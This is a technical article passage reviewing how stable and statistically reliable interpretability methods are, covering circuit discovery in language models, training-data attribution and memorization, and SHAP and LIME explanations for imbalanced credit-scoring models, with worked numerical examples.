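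The same problem affects the comparison between exact and approximate scores. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the approximation adds noise, but they report that approximate scores generally have a lower standard deviation than exact ones. The coefficient of variation rises because the means shrink even more. For example, an edge with an exact mean of 0.10 and standard deviation of 0.05 might have an approximate mean of 0.02 and standard deviation of 0.03. Its coefficient would triple from 0.5 to 1.5 even though its scores were less spread out. Saturation can shrink the means in this way because it flattens the gradient. An edge affected by saturation could be missing from every bootstrap circuit, so its false zero would look stable.

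Dividing by a small number also distorts a common measure of circuit quality. Unfaithfulness compares how much the output changes in the circuit and in the full model when a researcher switches from one prompt to another:

$$U=\left|1-\frac{\text{change in circuit}}{\text{change in full model}}\right|$$

If the circuit's output changes by 0.60 and the full model's by 0.80, unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the changes are 0.21 and 0.01, unfaithfulness is 20, although the gap is still 0.20. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extreme values usually came from prompts on which the full model's output barely changed. The gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts.

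### A stable core

The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so changes among weak edges can lower the index even when circuits agree on the strong ones. Suppose a method always keeps the same 10 strong edges and picks another 10 at random from 20 weaker, nearly tied candidates. Two such circuits will typically share 15 of their 25 distinct edges, giving an index of 0.6 even though they contain the same strong edges.

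One alternative is to weight edges by their scores. Each edge has a score in each of the two circuits, or zero if the circuit doesn't include it. The weighted overlap is the sum of the smaller scores divided by the sum of the larger ones. In the invented example, this gives (0.50 + 0.30)/(0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.09) = 0.81 instead of 0.5. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

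Varying several settings at once produced 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The most common edge was in 92% of the circuits, but only a handful were in more than 80%. All the circuits left out the remaining 98.6% of the model's edges, and the Jaccard index doesn't count this agreement. Some of these edges could still be false zeros, since most of the settings rely on similar gradient approximations.

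Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, directly tested whether a core is enough to perform a task. They gave five Pythia models sequences whose opening words reappeared at the end, and the model had to predict the word that had followed them the first time. They used common words in some datasets and rare words in others, and found 75 circuits. The circuits had different edges, but in every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges specific to one group also helped with words from the other groups. The test could have missed small effects, since it had less than 80% power to detect accuracy differences below a threshold that ranged from 0.013 to 0.026 across models.

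They used a different method, ACDC, which removes edges one at a time and measures the effect by patching. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15%. The core they found may therefore be absent from circuits produced by the methods that Méloux and colleagues tested.

Unstable edges matter less in applications that average over the whole circuit. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to calculate steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the circuits found from two samples of examples had an overlap of only 0.58, but the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. Two samples are weak evidence of how stable the vectors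 are in general.

Changing the method can produce circuits with much less in common. In the preregistered study *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of published settings on the name task in GPT-2 small. Fewer than half produced a circuit, and the median overlap between those circuits was 4%. The two most common conclusions were that the behavior depends mainly on early layers and many components (41% of circuits) and that it depends mainly on late layers and few components (28%).

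Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same examples right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This counts against a common core, but not decisively. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges and answered only about half of the examples correctly. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so two of them would agree on roughly 90% of examples by chance. For these large circuits, kappa depends on the few examples they get wrong and can't show whether they reach their correct answers in the same way.

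### Better scores and different wordings

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method, and a better method can reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues proposed CEAP, which multiplies the change in activation during each step by the gradient at that step. Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in one step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the next, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is the actual effect on the output in this simple case.

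CEAP and EAP-IG were compared on four samples of 1,000 prompts each, separately for each template (a fixed sentence pattern filled with different words). CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, without being less faithful to the model.

More precise scores do not help when different wordings use different edges. Wu and colleagues found two groups of templates for verb forms in GPT-2 small. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, but those from different groups shared almost no edges.

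An edge's average score over both groups depends on the share of prompts from each. If an edge scores 0.20 on one group and 0 on the other, it averages 0.12 when 60% of the prompts come from the first group and 0.08 when 40% do. A cutoff of 0.10 therefore includes the edge in the circuit only with the first mix. More prompts would make either average more precise but would not show which mix is right. This dependence on the mix is compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found under paraphrasing, because similar mixes of wordings give similar averages even if the model uses different edges for each wording.

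### Reporting stability

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Of the eight combinations in the table above, only GPT-2 small's single-edge circuit passes.

The threshold also can't detect when a circuit depends entirely on the attribution method. That circuit was perfectly stable under resampling, but when Méloux and colleagues averaged gradients between saved activations instead of between inputs, they got a circuit of 21 edges that did not include the original edge. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 5% and 6% of prompts.

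The threshold is also stricter for small circuits. When two circuits of the same size differ by one edge, their overlap is 0.90 if they have 20 edges, 0.78 if they have eight, and 0.5 if they have three. A small circuit can pass only if most samples give exactly the same edges. This makes the threshold hard to meet for the name task in Llama, where many of the circuits had fewer than 10 edges.

Reporting on each edge separately avoids this problem and shows which parts of the circuit are uncertain. *CIRCUS* (2026) counts how often each edge appears across a range of settings and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) finds circuits from many random subsets of the prompts. It marks a component as in or out only if nearly all the subsets agree, and otherwise leaves it undecided. Edge C in the invented example would be undecided,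 because it depends on prompt 1.

Their method also guarantees that, with high confidence, decisions will stay the same if a researcher adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ prompts:

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

$p$ is the probability that each prompt is left out of a subset, and $\tau$ is the share of subsets that must agree. With $p=0.9$ and $\tau=0.99$, the guarantee covers six changes. Raising $p$ to 0.99 would extend it to 66, but each subset would keep only about 1% of the prompts.

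On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits, with equal or better accuracy. But the guarantee covers only stability, so if EAP-IG gives an important edge a score near zero on every subset, the method will certify that the edge is outside the circuit.

### Random networks as a baseline

An explanation can be stable even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares three authors with the stability study, collects reports of plausible explanations for networks with random weights. Many of these reports involve sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break a model's activations into a small number of understandable features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from random and trained networks received similar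 interpretability scores.

In a related experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but set parts of the autoencoder to random values. These autoencoders got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

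The Dead Salmons paper proposes testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, such as the same network with random weights. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and to $B$ random ones, scores how well each explanation fits, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough for a test at the 5% level.

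The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, beat random guessing at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. These experiments do not test circuits. For a circuit, the fit would be how well it reproduces the network's behavior.

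One objection is that random networks still contain information. The autoencoder study notes that they may preserve structure in their inputs, and the Dead Salmons paper agrees that much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the word embeddings, the numbers that represent words before the first layer. A probe can therefore be right that the information is present and still fail the test, because the comparison measures how much the trained layers add. In the paper's test on the locations of places, the trained embeddings were kept and only the later layers were randomized. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

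Another objection comes from a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, who was summarizing replies from interpretability researchers. The commenter accepts the autoencoder result but attributes part of it to the automated process that interprets the features. If so, better scoring of the explanations might separate trained networks from random ones. The Dead Salmons paper responds to the general hope for better methods that many proposed improvements, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies.

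A random baseline can also mislead if the comparison pools circuits of different sizes. Mahale converted each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers matter most. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed for 27% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42% of pairs of random edge sets. With all sizes pooled, the discovered circuits looked worse than random, because the statements differed for 73% of their pairs, compared with 68% for random sets with the same mix of sizes. Random sets of 1,000 or more edges lower the pooled random figure because they touch every component and always produce the same statement.

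### When several circuits are correct

Even with unlimited prompts and exact scores, there may be no single correct circuit. The Dead Salmons paper describes a network whose input is 0 or 1 and whose two components, A and B, each copy that input. The output is 1 if either component is 1, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network perfectly. If a method keeps only one of these circuits, a slight change in the prompts could change which one it keeps. Méloux and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why some of GPT-2 small's overlaps fall into separate clusters, although a few edges near the cutoff could also produce such clusters.

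Some researchers would choose the simplest of these circuits. That rules out {A, B}, but A and B are interchangeable, so they can't use simplicity to choose between {A} and {B}. They can test the circuits with further experiments. If they set A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0, so {B} is ruled out. The same experiment on B rules out {A}, leaving {A, B} as the only circuit that matches the network in every case. In a large language model, where backup components may act only on some prompts, researchers don't know in advance which experiments would distinguish the candidate circuits.

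## The influence of a single training example

Researchers also use attribution scores to trace a model's output back to its training data. If an image classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, they may want to know which training images led to the error. Training-data attribution scores a training example by how much the model's loss on a test case would change if the model were retrained without it:

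$$\tau(z_j,z)=L(z;\theta_{\setminus j})-L(z;\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the test case, $z_j$ is the training example, $\theta$ is the model trained on all the data, and $\theta_{\setminus j}$ is the model trained without $z_j$. The loss measures how wrong the model is, so a positive score means the example helped.

Retraining once for every example is too expensive for most models. An influence function instead estimates the change from the trained model alone:

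$$\tau(z_j,z)\approx\frac1N\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_j)$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, the gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Suppose a model predicts 5 for everyone, the average of its ten training values. Removing a training value of 14 lowers the prediction to 4, and the same kind of calculation gives an estimate of 4.1. Gradient dot products take less computation because they leave out $H$. They are positive when a training step that lowers the loss on the training example would also lower the loss on the test case.

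### Retraining noise

A neural network usually starts training from random weights and processes its examples in random batches. Two runs on the same data therefore produce different models, so even the exact leave-one-out score depends on which runs a researcher compares. Researchers usually aim to estimate the average of this score over all possible runs.

That average can be very hard to measure. Suppose the loss on a test case has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, and removing one example raises the average loss by 0.001. Comparing one run with the example and one without it gives the wrong sign 49% of the time. Detecting the effect with 80% power takes about $2\times(2.8\times0.05/0.001)^2=39{,}200$ runs with the example and the same number without it. Giving each pair of runs the same starting weights and batch order cancels some of the noise. If the paired losses have a correlation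 of 0.9, about 3,920 pairs are enough.

### An early test on small image datasets

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise for every pair of training and test images in two small datasets. The first had 150 training and 900 test images of three handwritten digits from MNIST, and the second had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. For each dataset, they trained a small network ten times and saved it after each of the last five passes through the data, which gave 50 models. They then did the same with each training image left out in turn.

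They then tested whether each influence differed from zero. The table gives the average p-value over all pairs, where a high p-value means noise could easily explain the result.

| Data | What varied between runs | Leave-one-out | Influence function | Gradient dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.352 | 0.363 |
| MNIST | Batch order only | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
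| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order only | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that noise often dominates the influence of a single example, and that people should trust these scores only for the rare pairs with low noise. Noise was a bigger problem in a larger model. When only batch order varied, the average leave-one-out p-value on MNIST rose from 0.025 for the small network to 0.786 for a vision transformer. They also warned against methods that are more stable than the effect they estimate. On MNIST with varying starting weights, a normalized gradient dot product had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the exact scores.

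### Problems with the p-values

The test has a flaw that makes p-values too low. It compares each of the 50 models trained with an image to each of the 50 trained without it, then divides the variance of the differences by the number of pairings:

$$t=\frac{\text{average difference}}{\sqrt{s^2/2500}}$$

But the 2,500 pairings come from only 100 models, so they are not 2,500 independent measurements. Even if all the models were independent, the standard error should be calculated with a sample size of 50 instead of 2,500, so it is too small by a factor of about 7. Models saved a few passes apart in the same run also resemble each other. If they were practically identical, each side of the comparison would have only ten independent models, and the standard error would be too small by a factor of about 16.

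When there is no effect, a valid test produces p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. If the standard error were 7 times too small, the average would fall to about 0.09, and if it were 16 times too small, to about 0.04. The average of 0.025 for MNIST is not far below 0.04, so it is weak evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' inference that almost every training image affects almost every test image.

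The CIFAR-10 average has the opposite problem. At 0.692, it is well above 0.5, probably because the runs with and without an image share their starting weights, which the test doesn't account for. Suppose three runs with an image have losses of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90, and the matching runs without it have losses of 0.11, 0.51 and 0.91. Removing the image raises the loss by exactly 0.01 in each matched pair. But across all nine pairings of a run with the image and a run without it, the differences range from −0.79 to 0.81, and the formula returns a p-value of about 0.95.

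An average p-value is also hard to interpret. If a valid test found overwhelming evidence of influence for a third of the pairs and the rest had no effect, the average would be about 0.33, the same as for MNIST. But a 5% threshold would flag about 12,500 of the 250,000 CIFAR-10 pairs even if no image had any influence, so some of the low-noise pairs may be chance findings. The paper also gives two values, 0.623 and 0.487, for the same CIFAR-10 figure with varying batch order.

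The p-values therefore can't show what share of influences are noise. Comparing rows is more informative because they all use the same formula, and it suggests that starting weights add more noise than batch order does. In another experiment, which didn't use the test, Nguyen and colleagues gave 10% of the training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by each one's influence on itself, which should put mislabeled images near the top. The share of wrong labels found this way varied widely from one trained model to another.

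Batch order can also change an example's score, as Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *f-INE*. They trained a network on part of MNIST in two orders that differed only in the positions of two images from the same class. Existing methods gave one of these images a high score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second.

### Rare examples with large influence

A single example can have a large effect when the dataset contains few others like it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) presents Feldman's theory that real data have a long tail of rare and atypical cases, and that a model has to memorize some of them to predict well. A model memorizes an example if it gets the label right after training on the example but would probably get it wrong otherwise. If the training set has only one photograph of a rare kind of truck, the model may have to memorize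 it to recognize another such truck in the test set.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They defined an example's influence as the change in the probability of a correct answer on a test case, averaged over training randomness. Measuring it directly for 50,000 examples, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about 5 million training runs. They instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so every model contributes to the estimate for every example, whether or not it was trained on that example.

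For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they trained 2,000 models, so about 1,400 saw any given image and 600 did not. If the models get a test image right half the time, the standard error of an influence is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1400}+\frac{0.25}{600}}\approx0.024$$

Feldman and Zhang counted only pairs of training and test images in which the influence was at least 0.15, about six standard errors, and the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25. They found 1,641 pairs. Noise alone would produce practically none, even among tens of millions of candidates. In most pairs, the two images were visibly similar.

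For 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, at least one training image passed both thresholds, and 1,298 of these test images depended strongly on just one. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that reliable pairs exist but are rare. Memorized images also mattered collectively. Removing the training images with memorization scores of at least 0.3, about 32% of the total, lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that models can also combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases.

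Training on random subsets of 70% of the data measures a different quantity from leaving one example out of the full dataset. Suppose two training photographs are near-duplicates, and either one alone raises the chance of recognizing a test image by 0.8. Leaving one out of the full dataset has no effect, because the other remains. But the other is missing from 30% of the random subsets, so each photograph gets a score of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Feldman and Zhang note that with subsets of half the data, their measure would be close to a Shapley value.

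In this setting, both noise and approximation error can produce false zeros. Feldman and Zhang found training images that influence individual MNIST test images, but they mention an earlier attempt that failed to find any. They also tried a shortcut in which they trained the network once on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on each subset. The shortcut completely failed to detect memorized examples. The earlier layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer could not undo most of its effect.

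### Removing groups of examples

The influence of a group is easier to measure because the effects of its examples can add up while the retraining noise stays about the same. If removing one example raises the loss by 0.001, removing 100 similar ones might raise it by 0.1. With the same standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, detecting that increase would take about four runs with the examples and four without, instead of 39,200 of each. If the 100 effects had random signs, the total would typically be only ten times a single effect, and detecting it would take about 390 runs of each.

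*LoRIF* (2026) includes experiments of both kinds with GPT-2 small. The single-example experiment used a training set of only 1,024 passages and left out 50 of them one at a time. It used 50 seeds, with matched starting weights and batches, for a total of 2,550 runs. The predicted effects had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured ones. The confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.41 accounts only for the choice of test passages, not the choice of the 50 training passages, so the real uncertainty is larger.

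The group experiments used the full training set of 232,585 passages and only three seeds. Removing the 128 passages with the highest scores for a given test passage, about 0.06% of the data, raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on that test passage by 0.87 on average. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring passages reduced it by 0.07. Larger removals had larger effects, but they also shortened training, which makes the comparison with the original model harder to interpret.

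Even large groups do not eliminate the noise. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied the standard way to test attribution methods, which trains models on many random subsets of the data and correlates their outputs with the method's predictions. They compared two variances: how much outputs vary between seeds for the same subset, and how much the average output varies between subsets. If the ratio of the first to the second is $\lambda$ and a researcher averages $R$ seeds per subset, the observed correlation is

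$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The table shows the highest correlation that perfect predictions could reach.

| Data | $\lambda$ | Limit with one seed | Limit with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| WikiText-2 text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| QNLI question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A researcher who used one seed on CIFAR-10 could therefore mistake a perfect method for a mediocre one. Vary and colleagues correct for this with as few as two seeds per subset, estimating the noise from the difference between the two results. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 and a single seed's noise has a variance of 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.7, so the true variance between subsets is 1.0. An observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes $0.30\times\sqrt{2.7/1.0}=0.49$. The correction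 improves the estimate of how well a method works overall, but it can't show which of the method's scores are right.

Measuring a group's effect also reveals little about the individual examples in it. Many methods score a group by adding its members' scores, which overcounts near-duplicates, as Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. Exact leave-one-out scores can undercount duplicates, because both examples in a duplicate pair can score zero.

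### Fixing the training run

Another way to deal with retraining noise is to measure influence on one particular model. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the starting weights and the batch order, so the same data always produce the same model and any change in the output comes from the change in the data. It computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the whole training run, instead of approximating it from the final model.

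When random sets of 1% of the training data were removed, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap arises because the older methods have a different target, the average over many runs. The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning small changes in an example's weight don't cause erratic changes in the result, so many standard training setups have to be modified first.

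Fixing the run answers a narrower question, which may be the one an engineer needs answered to explain a deployed model's error. But someone deciding which data to remove before training a new model needs effects that hold across runs, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) cautions that a ranking of data blocks from one seed may not hold for another. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging scores over several seeds for this purpose, which again raises the question of how many are enough.

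### Influence as a distribution

An average over training runs can hide how much an example's influence varies between runs. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful training examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but someone who plans to retrain once should probably remove the first, and someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

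They therefore define influence by how easily a statistical test could tell runs with an example from runs without it. In the standard case, the score $\mu$ is the distance between the averages of the two groups of runs, measured in standard deviations. Given a single run, a test with a 5% false-positive rate detects the example's removal 91% of the time when $\mu$ is 3, but only 7% of the time when $\mu$ is 0.2.

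This makes $\mu$ a signal-to-noise ratio, so a score near zero doesn't mean the average effect is small. An example that shifts the loss by 0.03 when runs vary by 0.01 has a score of 3. One that shifts it by 0.10 when runs vary by 0.50 has a score of 0.2, although its average effect is over three times as large.

Panda and colleagues estimate $\mu$ from a single training run by treating successive training steps as samples. Their scores were much more consistent across seeds than those of older methods, and they used the method to find planted examples that steered the opinions in Llama-3.1-8B's outputs. But a single run has only one set of starting weights, so it may miss some of the variation that initialization causes.

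Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, compare the whole distribution of outputs with and without an example. One of their measures is the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions it is

$$W=\sqrt{(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2}$$

where $m$ is the mean and $s$ the standard deviation. Suppose removing an example leaves the average loss at 0.50 but raises its standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.20. The average influence is exactly zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.15. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found MNIST images of a similar kind, whose removal changed the variance of the output a lot and its mean very little.

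They also ranked random sets of training examples by different measures. On MNIST, the top 10% by change in mean shared 54% of its members with the top 10% by Wasserstein distance, but only 11% with the top 10% by change in variance. With random rankings, the overlap would be about 10%. Most of the attribution methods they tested predicted changes in variance poorly, so a near-zero prediction from one of them is weak evidence that an example has no effect on how consistent training is.

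The results of Mlodozeniec and colleagues also help explain why attribution methods often fail leave-one-out tests. In an experiment on predicting the strength of concrete, the attribution predictions had almost no correlation with the results from individual retrained models. When they averaged the results over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. Noise in the individual measurements had hidden how good the predictions were.

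Some of these failures may have a cause other than noise. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites evidence that influence functions can track a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining, and that this quantity remains meaningful when the two disagree. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that influence functions agreed better with the effect of one extra training step than with full retraining. Their experiment had only ten runs per condition, too few to separate this explanation from noise. The concrete experiment used a small network and a compute-intensive method that follows the whole training run, so its result may not extend to less compute-intensive methods on large models.

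Two recent methods use distributions without retraining. In one, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) add noise to a trained model's parameters to sample many nearby models, then measure whether the losses on the training example and the test case rise and fall together. More samples reduce the sampling noise, but they would not correct the error if the procedure samples the wrong distribution of models. The samples also stay close to one trained model, so they do not show what would happen if training began from different starting weights.

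Tailor and colleagues score examples by how much more uncertain a prediction would become without them. Once the network is trained, this score depends on an example's input but not on its label. A correctly labeled image and a mislabeled copy would therefore get the same score, even if they pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

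## Explaining a rare class: mortgage defaults and frost

A model learns to predict a rare outcome from few examples, and a new sample of data may contain mostly different examples. If a lender refits its model on new data, the same applicant could get different reasons for the same rejection.

Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, found that SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable as defaults became rarer. They used data on UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 to create a series of datasets with smaller and smaller shares of defaults. Two public credit datasets gave similar results.

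### Fewer defaults or a lower default rate

Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, ran a similar experiment on four public datasets. They added logistic regression and neural networks to the mortgage study's two model types, random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. They set aside 300 loans from each dataset and resampled the rest into training sets with default rates from 1% to 30%. They then fitted 25 models of each kind at each rate and explained every model's predictions for those 300 loans.

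They measured stability with the coefficient of variation of each feature's score across the 25 models, averaged over all features. They also used a measure based on the variance of each feature's rank. A feature that ranks second, third and fourth in three explanations has a rank variance of 1, and one that always ranks fifth has a variance of 0.

The coefficient of variation of both SHAP and LIME scores rose as defaults became rarer, most sharply at default rates below 5%. Rankings usually became less stable too, although on two datasets SHAP's rankings did not worsen steadily. On the largest dataset, where 6.7% of borrowers default, scores also became less stable when the training sets contained 25% or more defaults, so a balanced training set was not always best.

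All the training sets drawn from one dataset were the same size, so a lower default rate also meant fewer defaults. Ballegeer and colleagues chose the largest size at which a 30% sample could include every available default. This implies roughly the following numbers:

| Dataset | Loans | Defaults in a 30% sample | Defaults in a 1% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 112,915 | 7,590 | 253 |
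| VUB | 18,667 | 3,110 | 104 |
| Home Equity | 5,960 | 1,130 | 38 |
| South German Credit | 1,000 | 210 | 7 |

Any model trained on seven defaults is likely to change if it is trained on a different seven. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a low default rate from the effect of having few defaults. A bank with a million loans and a 1% default rate has 10,000 defaults, and explanations of its model's predictions might be quite stable. A researcher could separate the two effects by holding the number of defaults fixed and adding repaid loans.

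The design also makes the 30% samples look more stable than they would be in practice, because all 25 contain the same defaults. Two 1% samples from the Home Equity data would share only about one of their 38 defaults.

As with circuits, the coefficient of variation can exaggerate instability when an average score is close to zero. Suppose nine of ten features have a coefficient of 0.2, and the tenth has an average score of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its coefficient is 10, which raises the average across all ten to 1.18, although no one would mention that feature in an explanation. The rank measure counts only features that reach the top ten in at least one explanation, but Give Me Some Credit has just ten features, so none are left out.

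### Unstable models and unstable explainers

A score can change in this experiment because the model is refitted each time, the background data come from the new training set, and the explanation method makes random draws. The first two change the quantity being estimated, and only the random draws are sampling noise. If one refitted model relies on income and another relies on debt, their explanations should differ.

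Rerunning the method on one model with fixed background data would isolate the sampling noise. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add:

$$s^2_{\text{total}}=s^2_{\text{refitting}}+s^2_{\text{explainer}}$$

For example, if a score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across refitted models and 0.01 across reruns on one model, the explainer accounts for only 4% of the variance. Using more SHAP samples would barely help, but having more defaults in the training data might.

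Ballegeer and colleagues measured only the total. They also tuned each model's settings once for each default rate, so the settings may explain some of the differences between rates. They report in their review that Chen and colleagues' mortgage study included two further indices, which Visani and colleagues had designed to measure the randomness in LIME's sampling.

### Training on the cost of each loan

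The main question for Ballegeer and colleagues was whether cost-sensitive training makes explanations less stable. Ordinary training gives every default the same weight. Cost-sensitive training gives more weight to expensive mistakes, using a loss such as

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}0.75\,A\,(1-s)&\text{if the borrower defaults}\\ C\,s&\text{if the borrower repays}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the predicted risk, $A$ is the loan amount and $C$ is the cost of turning away a good customer. The figure of 0.75 assumes that the bank loses three quarters of a loan when the borrower defaults.

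Scores from cost-sensitive models varied more at every default rate, and the gap widened as defaults became rarer. Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that costs blur the relationship between features and defaults, because a feature's importance then also depends on how expensive the defaulted loans were. For the smallest dataset, South German Credit, they add that very few loans may drive the model's behavior. A formula from survey statistics shows how strong that second effect could be. If cases have weights $w_i$, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of

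$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

cases. For nine defaulted loans of €10,000 and one of €200,000, this gives about 2. The lender has ten defaults, but the model learns from them almost as if it had two.

Cost-sensitive training also changes what the scores describe. Three of the four cost-sensitive models predicted default probabilities less accurately than a rule that assigns every borrower the average default rate. Their mean squared errors were 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.14 for the rule. A SHAP score of 0.10 from such a model therefore can't be read as ten percentage points of default risk.

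In an August 2025 talk on the study, Ballegeer and colleagues concluded that these models, in their current state, will fail to meet regulatory standards for explanations. In the paper, they say more cautiously that regulation may limit the models' use. Neither the talk nor the paper compares the results with a numerical standard. A bank might not lose much by avoiding these models, since cost-sensitive XGBoost cut costs by 49.1% on average and ordinary XGBoost cut them by 47.5%. The eight models' savings did not differ significantly, though a test on four datasets could easily miss a moderate difference.

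### Small errors in an applicant's data

Explanations can also be unstable when the model stays the same. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, trained each model once and calculated exact Shapley values, which removes both refitting and random draws. They then made 20 slightly altered copies of each case by adding about 3% noise to its numerical features, and measured how far the scores moved:

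$$\text{stability}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average change in the scores}}{\text{average size of the original scores}}\right)$$

Both averages give a feature a weight proportional to one divided by its rank, so changes in the top few features matter most.

They compared models trained on the original data with models trained after SMOTE, a common remedy for class imbalance that adds artificial cases of the rarer class. That class makes up 30% of the German Credit data (borrowers who are bad risks) and 16% of the staff attrition data (employees who leave).

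| Model | German Credit, original | German Credit, SMOTE | Staff attrition, original | Staff attrition, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.867 |

SMOTE made little difference on German Credit and reduced stability for every model on staff attrition. Imbalance may not be the reason, because the datasets differ in other ways. For example, only 7 of the 20 German Credit features are numerical, so the noise left most of the features unchanged.

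The more stable explanations did not come from the more useful models. A common measure of how well a model finds a rare class is the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

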